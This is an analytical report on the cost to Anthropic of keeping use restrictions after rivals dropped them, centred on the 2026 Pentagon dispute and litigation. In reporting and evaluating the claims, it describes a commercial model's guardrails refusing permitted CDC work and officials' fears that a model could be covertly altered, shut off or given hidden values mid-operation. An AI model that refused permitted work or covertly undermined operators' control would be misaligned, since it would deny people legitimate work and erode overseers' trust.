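# What it costs an AI developer to keep use restrictions that its rivals have dropped

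## Use restrictions, how rivals loosened them, and what counts as a cost

Leading AI developers sell access to their large models under a published usage policy, which forms part of the contract with each customer. The policy bans customers from using the model for certain purposes, such as building weapons or tracking people without their consent. These bans are use restrictions. Since 2024, several American developers have loosened their restrictions, above all for military, intelligence and police work. A developer that keeps a restriction after its main rivals have loosened or dropped theirs is a holdout. A holdout may lose contracts, customers and political goodwill, but it may also gain some.

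The central case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It declined domestic surveillance work in 2025, and in early 2026 it refused to give the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) unrestricted lawful use of Claude. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and forbidding defence contractors to do business with the company. In August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

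### What a usage policy can and cannot do

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. The first is training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. The second is a set of safeguards that monitor traffic in real time, detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. The third is the usage policy, which the customer promises to follow. Unlike the other two layers, the policy works only to the extent that the customer keeps that promise.

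Anthropic's government work shows the difference between technical and contractual restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. The obstacle was technical, because the agency was putting specialist questions to a model set up for the general public. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has much weaker technical restrictions. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court called the restrictions on Pentagon work "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot enforce them through technology and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model, so it might never learn that an analyst had broken them.

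In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI defended its Pentagon deal by arguing that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies, and that filters on its own cloud servers, with security-cleared staff involved, protect better against unacceptable use. OpenAI had an interest in defending the deal, but its argument agrees with the court's findings on the limits of a contract clause alone.

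Restrictions also differ from customer to customer. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lets the company tailor its rules for a government body if it judges the safeguards adequate. Foreign intelligence analysis is given as an example of a use it might allow, while weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance are among those that remain prohibited. Press accounts of the dispute sometimes obscure these differences. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quoted the general policy, which bans making weapons and tracking people for "battlefield management applications". By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions. The court found that it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.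 Anthropic had therefore loosened its terms too, and its later dispute with the Pentagon concerned those two prohibited uses.

### How rivals loosened theirs

OpenAI was the first to loosen its restrictions, on 10 January 2024. Its usage policy had banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, giving "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept (2024) reported that week that the company had quietly deleted the military wording. OpenAI confirms the date in the changelog to its *Usage policies* (2026), but describes the revision only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service. A spokesperson quoted in Verdict gave a fuller reason, saying that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether a ban on "military" uses ruled out such work.

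The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* compares the old and new wording and reports that OpenAI kept a ban on using its service to harm people, with weapons as the example. The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 keeps the weapons ban, requires OpenAI to approve any national security, intelligence or police use, and lets the company grant particular partners exceptions case by case. In its published national security principles, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance and decisions over the use of force without appropriate human judgement. These written limits are close to the two that Anthropic kept, but the companies differed over what they would accept in the Pentagon contract itself.

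Meta followed on 4 November 2024, the date of its partner Lockheed Martin's (2024) announcement, by opening its Llama models to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen partner companies. One of them, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg appealed to patriotism and to the hope that American open models would become the world's standard. David Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, gave the commercial contest equal weight. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* noted that Meta's general ban on military, warfare and espionage uses still applied to other developers, so the change was an exception for the US government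 and its suppliers.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the section of its 2018 AI principles in which it pledged not to pursue certain applications, including weapons. The pledge concerned Google's own conduct more than its customers'. SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as covering surveillance technologies in general, but the wording quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025) covered only technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google's *Responsible AI* explained the new principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership, in which the company believes democracies should lead. Google kept a commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, along with product terms that forbid illegal use. Beyond that, Google now decides for itself whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

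All three companies kept some limits at this stage. They replaced flat bans with approvals, exceptions and balancing tests, which let them say yes to customers they trusted. Anthropic's stricter terms did not yet put it at a visible disadvantage. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Breaking Defense reported.

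### The "all lawful uses" term

The Pentagon then asked for more in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause, also called "all lawful uses", replaces the vendor's list of forbidden purposes with a single limit, the law. The vendor then has no contractual ground to object to a use unless the use is illegal.

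Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its negotiator with Anthropic, defended the demand on democratic grounds. He told reporters, in remarks published by Breaking Defense, that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own limits is making policy that belongs to them. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a Minnesota law professor, accepts this point in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. He observes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. However, he opposed the penalties that the Pentagon was threatening.

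Michael also had a practical complaint, SecurityWeek reported. Over three months of talks, he gave Anthropic scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, and each time the company offered an exception. He concluded that he could not list in advance everything the military might want from AI over the next twenty years. This is probably the buyer's best argument, because it holds even if both sides act in good faith.

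His other worry, he told Fortune (2026), was that some guardrail or refusal would stop the model in the middle of a fight, at a time when the Pentagon had no alternative supplier. But refusals come from training or filters, not contract clauses, and could persist under an "all lawful uses" term. The Pentagon could fix its dependence on one supplier by adding another. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, addresses the worry more directly by requiring national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which their people depend, or prevent its use.

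Much then depends on what the law covers. Rozenshtein notes that Congress wrote the surveillance statutes long before software could monitor millions of people at once, and that it has set no substantive rules on which military uses of AI are permissible. The argument for deferring to elected lawmakers is somewhat weaker where they have not yet legislated. A writer for Tech Policy Press inferred from the Pentagon's stance that it considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some cases, but OpenAI reported after its own negotiations that the department considers it illegal. The parties may mean different things by "domestic mass surveillance."

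The problem is worse for weapons, because much of the relevant "law" consists of the Pentagon's own rules. Michael cited the department's regulations on autonomy as a sufficient safeguard. The main one is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, and in June 2026 the White House ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year. A vendor that accepts the term therefore accepts limits that its customer can rewrite, unless the contract holds the customer to the rules in force at signing, as OpenAI says its contract does.

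Civilian agencies have moved in the same direction, but more tentatively. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause that would override vendors' own terms and give the government an irrevocable licence "for any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Baker Botts. By June the agency had pulled back from that licence in a revised draft, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

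### Forgone, imposed and net cost

A company that refuses such a term can lose money in two ways. The first, forgone cost, is the business it loses only because it will not do the work. For example, the Pentagon wants a model without restrictions, Anthropic will not supply one, and the Pentagon buys elsewhere. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a study based on a survey and interviews of decision-makers at AI firms, found that they consider the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

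An imposed cost is a further loss that someone inflicts because the company refused. Rozenshtein drew this distinction a week before the ban, arguing that the Pentagon may change contractors but that forcing its other contractors to drop Anthropic would amount to a secondary boycott. Eight of the ten largest US companies reportedly used Anthropic's products, so a boycott could reach far beyond military work. Judge Rita Lin (2026) kept to the same distinction when she suspended the government's measures in March 2026. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other providers.

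An imposed cost can be lawful. Under the June memorandum, agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A developer could lawfully lose a contract that had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, and that loss would still be an imposed cost. So would the loss of a private customer that drops Claude out of caution, without being ordered to.

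Net cost is the sum of the forgone and imposed costs, minus the value of the customers, staff and goodwill that the refusal brings in. If it is negative, the company gained from refusing. Staff and goodwill have no market price, so any single dollar figure will be incomplete.

Even the part that does have a price is hard to measure, because it depends on a counterfactual: what the company would have earned had it complied. In terms of revenue,

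net cost = revenue had the company complied − revenue after it refused.

A company's accounts show what it earned after refusing, but not what it would have earned by complying. Growth, which is this year's revenue minus last year's, therefore doesn't measure what the refusal cost. Suppose a company earned $10 billion in the year before a refusal and $30 billion in the year after. If it would have earned $33 billion by complying, the refusal cost it $3 billion. If it would have earned $28 billion, the refusal brought in an extra $2 billion. Revenue tripled in both cases. The growth figures that AI companies announce are also often run rates, which multiply a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year, rather than revenue actually earned.

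Estimates of what Anthropic lost by keeping its restrictions tend to come from parties with a stake in the answer. *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported Anthropic's argument in court that the government's ban could cost it billions in lost revenue. That forecast covered only the ban, not the contract Anthropic had given up or any customers it had gained. Rivals' growth is also a poor measure. If OpenAI picks up the work that Anthropic loses, OpenAI's growth overstates how much Anthropic would have grown by complying. Complying might also have harmed Anthropic. It told the court that giving up the restrictions would erode its founding purpose, and some of the people who joined for that purpose might have left.

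A single customer's decision to cancel, pause or sign, made on a known date and for a stated reason, is better evidence. Adding up the cancellations gives a minimum for the losses, since it leaves out customers who would have made contact if not for the restrictions.

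## Anthropic's 2025 refusal of domestic surveillance work

Four months before Hegseth's memorandum on "any lawful use", Anthropic was already at odds with the Trump administration over police work. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) broke the story on the news site Semafor in September 2025. It reported that Anthropic had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and would not make an exception to its usage policy. Albergotti's sources were two senior officials who spoke anonymously. Anthropic declined to comment.

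Albergotti reported that Anthropic was limiting the use of Claude by the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) because they conduct surveillance. He did not link any declined request to a particular agency, or report how many requests there were or what the work was worth. Contractors could get Claude through Amazon's GovCloud service. According to the officials, it was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so some contractors could not simply switch to a rival.

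Almost everything known about these requests comes from that one article. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* retold it without new reporting. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* added an unnamed source, who confirmed that the policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance and that agencies were using Claude for other security work, such as cybersecurity. An Anthropic representative told Gizmodo about Claude Gov's security approvals. Neither the source nor the representative confirmed that the company had turned a contractor away. The officials also had an interest in making Anthropic look unreasonable, but their account is plausible because Anthropic's published rules called for refusals of this kind.

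### The clause in force, and OpenAI's

Anthropic changed the wording of those rules on 15 September 2025, the same week Semafor's article appeared, so the requests it had "recently" declined probably fell under the older text. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) barred customers from using Claude to "target or track a person’s physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent", with facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. A separate line banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", with two exceptions. Police could use Claude for back-office work such as training, call centre support, accounting and summarising documents. They could also use it to analyse data to find missing persons, including in human trafficking cases, provided this did not impair anyone's civil liberties or human rights.

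The section's heading in the new version referred to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes", which implies that Anthropic allowed some other law enforcement uses. Gizmodo's quotations show that the new version still banned tracking people without their consent. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the old exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted. The company said that it had changed only the language, not what customers could do.

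Albergotti reported that OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", and took this to imply that police could carry out legal monitoring. OpenAI's test was whether the monitoring was authorised, while Anthropic's was whether the person being monitored had consented. If the FBI had a court order to intercept a suspect's calls and wanted to use a model to search the transcripts, OpenAI's clause would seem to allow it because a judge had authorised the monitoring. Anthropic's clause would forbid it because the suspect had not consented. OpenAI's wording did not specify who had to give the authorisation, and Gizmodo concluded only that it "may not rule out" legal monitoring.

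Albergotti reported that other developers also restricted surveillance, but with more specific examples and often with exceptions for law enforcement. Google had dropped its pledge on surveillance technology in February 2025. Anthropic appears to have been a holdout on police surveillance by September 2025, but the only evidence for its rivals' terms is Albergotti's summary and one phrase he quoted from OpenAI's policy.

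### The officials' objections

The officials complained that Anthropic used vague terms, which it could interpret broadly. Albergotti agreed that the company had not defined "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context. The phrase does not appear in the 2024 policy. It comes from Anthropic's help page on exceptions for government customers, which does not define it.

Anthropic could fairly answer that the policy itself was more concrete than the phrase. It banned tracking people without their consent, as well as nearly all police applications, which left little doubt that using Claude to follow a suspect's movements was prohibited. Some cases were still unclear. Police could use Claude to summarise documents but not to track a person's communications, so an agent who wanted a summary of a suspect's seized emails could not easily tell which rule applied.

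Anthropic has since made its restrictions more specific, which suggests that the complaint had some merit. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of banned surveillance, such as monitoring people's online activities or movements without notification or consent. The company's *Usage Policy* now explicitly bans "monitoring in law enforcement investigations", extends the ban to the analysis of data collected earlier, and exempts legal research by police and courts. A Lawfare writer who backed the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon in March 2026 still advised it that its red lines "need some refinement".

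The officials also worried that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively, for political reasons. They had some grounds for suspicion, since the company had opposed a bill that would have stopped US states from regulating AI. That same month it had also become the only major AI developer to support a safety bill in California. But the restriction was older than the administration, since Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had already banned covert tracking and predictive policing. When Anthropic revised its terms in 2024, it increased the number of countries whose police could use Claude for tasks such as call centre support.

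Anthropic could still have applied an old rule unevenly, but to show this the officials would have needed a case in which it let one agency do what it refused another. Albergotti reported none. Anthropic had, however, left itself room for such choices. When it decides whether to tailor its terms for a government body, it considers the agency's legal powers, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, and the agency's willingness "to engage in ongoing dialogue with Anthropic". Outsiders cannot check how the company weighs these factors. On paper, though, domestic surveillance stayed banned even for agencies that qualified for an exception.

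One official objected more fundamentally that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Albergotti sympathised, and compared Claude with ordinary software. Microsoft has no say in whether an agency with an Office licence uses Excel to list pencils or weapons. Gizmodo's writer accepted that the judgement was moral, but thought Anthropic was also protecting itself legally, because US law enforcement has surveilled people without warrants before.

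Anthropic gave a better answer in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. It argued in a public statement that mass domestic surveillance is legal only to the extent that the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This second argument concerns how well the product works, which its maker is in a good position to judge, and it doesn't really apply to a spreadsheet.

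These arguments apply most strongly to bulk analysis of purchased data. They are much weaker when a judge has authorized the police to monitor a single suspect, because the law already addresses that kind of monitoring. Anthropic's 2025 clause forbade both. In its later dispute with the Pentagon, the company defended a narrower restriction, on *mass* surveillance of Americans, which is easier to justify.

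### The CDC's refused prompts

In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which the government later cited as evidence that the company's restrictions made its products unreliable. Unlike in the case Semafor reported, Anthropic was willing to support the work the agency was trying to do.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that once the company learned of the problem, it "worked promptly" with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The repair may have taken a while, since Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved" in an email to the Pentagon from an exchange that began in December 2025. The court found no indication that the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome or believed Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even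 negligently.

The episode had no visible commercial cost, but it gave the government an argument in the litigation over the 2026 ban. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes a July hearing where the government's lawyer, James Harlow, called the episode "an additional risk factor". Judge Lin objected that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions. Harlow replied that a guardrail had nonetheless blocked a permitted use, and that the Pentagon feared the same could happen when the safety of troops and civilians was at stake.

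Harlow was right that safeguards can block legitimate work. But the CDC example is weak evidence about the Pentagon's own version of Claude, in which the monitor cannot intervene, and even weaker evidence about contractual use restrictions, which did not contribute to the CDC's trouble.

### What the refusal cost in 2025

Anthropic's government business grew through 2025 with its restrictions in place. US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The court lists what followed:

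| Date | Approval or agreement |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Authorisation for the most sensitive unclassified government data, under the federal cloud security programme (FedRAMP High) and its Pentagon equivalent |
| July 2025 | Two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| August 2025 | Agreement with the General Services Administration to offer Claude to all three branches of government |

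The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Under the August agreement, agencies could get Claude for $1. Some came to depend on it. A Food and Drug Administration employee told NOTUS in 2026 that the agency had spent a year training its reviewers to use a language model, and that Claude was by far the most useful tool available.

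All of these arrangements continued through the dispute over police work, at least until the ban of February 2026. The court found it undisputed that the government had consistently praised Anthropic during the two years its preferred restrictions applied. Ramasamy testified that, outside the negotiations over those restrictions, government customers had given the company only positive feedback on Claude's performance. He is an interested witness, but the government did not contest the point.

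Anthropic must have given up some revenue, because the contractors wanted to use Claude for work that it would not allow, and they would presumably have paid to do so. Nobody has published a figure. The amount was probably small compared with the Pentagon agreement, though this is a guess, and even the $200 million was a ceiling, not a guaranteed payment. The $1 fee suggests that Anthropic was not yet trying to make money from ordinary federal users and was more likely trying to get agencies used to Claude. If so, the larger risk was to its future sales.

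The visible consequence for Anthropic was hostility from the administration, but the surveillance refusal accounts for only part of it. Albergotti wrote that the refusal had "deepened" existing hostility, and Anthropic's positions on AI regulation had also angered the administration. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, attacked the company over regulation in October 2025. A developer that kept the same surveillance clause but stayed out of the debate on regulation might have provoked less anger.

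Albergotti predicted that Anthropic's politics "could end up hurting its government business". The ban came five months later, but little directly connects it to the refusals of 2025. In his memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, Emil Michael relied on the company's contract terms with the Pentagon, its statements to the press and its questions about a military operation. The passages the court quotes contain nothing about the FBI, the Secret Service or ICE. But the officials' third complaint came up again at the July 2026 hearing, when Harlow warned that Anthropic might build a "corporate moral judgment" into a future version of its model.

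## How a contract dispute became a government-wide ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff access to generative AI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every use restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The escalation is unusually well documented because the government filed its emails and memoranda on the public docket and neither side disputed most of the facts in court.

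From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave an example of such warfare in which Claude identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon on its own. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

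The argument about reliability would no longer apply once the models became good enough, but Anthropic also objected to surveillance on moral grounds. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on 27 February, called mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights". The Pentagon therefore had some reason to think that better models would not settle the whole dispute.

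Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January turned the demand made of Anthropic into a rule for every AI supplier. He put the instruction under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On paper, the rule left Michael little room to grant exceptions.

The argument also became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth, referring to the talks, said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained by email about the "noise" in the press. The Pentagon was also at odds with other AI developers. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes wider tensions in late 2025 over intellectual property and the permitted uses of AI systems.

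### The ultimatum and the two posts

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

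Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

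Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. The threats were consistent as bargaining tactics, since both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. But the law allows a designation only if it is necessary to reduce a real risk, and a threat to requisition the same product suggests that Hegseth saw little risk.

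Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. New contract language arrived overnight, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that it made "virtually no progress" on the main issues and that the apparent compromise came with legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

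At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Later that day, Anthropic said it had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the status of the talks.

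Civilian agencies started to comply within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, a service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The Treasury followed on Monday, 2 March.

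The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael completed his risk memorandum on 2 March, one business day after the two posts, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter the next day. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it. He later explained that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers.

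### What each measure forbade, and to whom

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary. Anthropic would also have lost this business if the contracts had ended in the ordinary way, but the rest of the government's response went much further.

| Measure | Who had to comply | What it forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology, after up to six months for some agencies |
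| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company doing business with the military | All commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Buying Anthropic's products for national security systems, directly or through a subcontract |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Anthropic's products in the department's "covered procurements" of information technology |
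| Removal order, 5 March | All parts of the Pentagon and its contractors | Keeping Anthropic's products on Pentagon systems beyond 180 days, or using them on defence contracts |

The two designations rest on different statutes. Congress passed what became 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, military command or weapons. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied such a designation to an American company.

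Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt its function, and it lets an agency bar a supplier from both the agency's direct contracts and subcontracts for its work. In its petition for review, Anthropic (2026) quoted a notice, sent on 4 March, stating that Claude's use in "covered procurements" presented such a risk. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company did not receive the underlying determination until 19 March.

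If a company makes both fighter jets and airliners, the Section 3252 designation would stop it from building Claude into the fighter's mission software. The removal order would extend the ban to its other defence contracts. Hegseth's post would also have barred it from using Claude to answer emails from airlines. The post covered sales to Anthropic too, so a cloud provider with military contracts could not have rented servers to Anthropic.

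Hegseth had no legal power to forbid such unrelated business. Anthropic told its customers so on the evening of his post, explaining that a Section 3252 designation could affect only their work on Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded that the wider ban had no basis in statute, but Hegseth did not withdraw it, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer refused to agree to an order blocking it. The district court noted that the Pentagon could also enforce the ban informally by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it, so a contractor that knew the ban was unlawful could still have a good commercial reason to obey.

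Losing civilian agencies and contractors' private business was clearly an imposed cost. The ban on Claude in defence contract work is harder to classify. The Pentagon had asked from the start for terms that covered its contractors, so Anthropic would have lost some of that work anyway by refusing. But the removal order also covered harmless uses, such as a contractor's routine coding, that neither of Anthropic's restrictions affected.

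The Pentagon had a practical reason for a ban that broad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's view that Hegseth wanted a "clean break" instead of a slow and uncertain inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. This is a reasonable argument for excluding Claude from all defence work, but it does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using it or why a defence contractor could not use it for a private client.

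### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's answers

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the negotiations had begun as a "potentially manageable" matter and that Anthropic's conduct had turned them into an unacceptable national security threat. In his account, the company had insisted on limits beyond those set by law, claimed a role in approving operations, attacked the Pentagon through the press, and questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model if it believed the military had crossed one of its red lines.

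Michael later traced the claim about Anthropic approving operations to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said the company's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. His worry was reasonable, because a commander under attack should not have to depend on reaching a supplier by phone.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never believed a private company should be involved in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The company had also said that, to the best of its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected any government mission. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies. The parties' accounts are compatible, because a fixed ban on autonomous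 weapons gives the vendor no part in individual operations, but Anthropic's offer to waive the ban case by case would have given it one. Anthropic probably made the offer to be flexible, but it gave Michael his best evidence of a veto.

Michael's complaint about active operations concerned an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned an operation in a remark to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record identified the supplier as Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

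Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the government took any measures, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in that operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or morality, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. The two official accounts also differ. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions barred the use, which left the Pentagon uncertain that Claude would perform as needed. But Michael had written that the existing contract "clearly permitted" it. If Michael was right, the terms were not in doubt and the executive had only asked a question.

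In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that a model installed on Pentagon systems does not change, and that the company cannot access it or switch it off. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and outside cloud providers have tested it. The government offered no contrary evidence. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

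New versions were a more serious concern. The government argued that Anthropic could build its moral views into a future model without telling anyone, and that the Pentagon might not notice. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the government's lawyers as calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. The appeals court wrote, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber", so it could not avoid the problem by keeping the version it had already tested.

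Anthropic openly trains values into Claude. The D.C. Circuit pointed to the written constitution the company uses in training, which includes principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The court also noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing some tasks for government users. A buyer could reasonably expect more such refusals from a developer that trains its model this way and publicly objects to certain military uses.

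Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each model on prompts resembling its real tasks and decides for itself when to deploy a new one. Testing cannot rule out every hidden behaviour, but the government gave no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government said Anthropic differed from other developers because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. It also told the court that the risk existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting "all lawful uses".

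To explain the loss of trust, Michael wrote in the memorandum that Anthropic had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's terms was no sign that it would secretly sabotage a model, though a supplier that publicises confidential talks may well be a difficult partner. Hegseth had also commented publicly on the dispute. This part of the memorandum later became important evidence in Anthropic's claim of unlawful retaliation.

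### The talks that continued, and Amodei's leaked memo

Negotiations continued for at least a day after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei what appears to have been updated contract language, commenting "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier he had called the company "hostile" and its risk to national security "unacceptable". In court, the government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if its real complaint had been Anthropic's public statements. Judge Lin instead inferred from the continued talks that officials wanted to punish the company publicly and might then have quietly made a deal.

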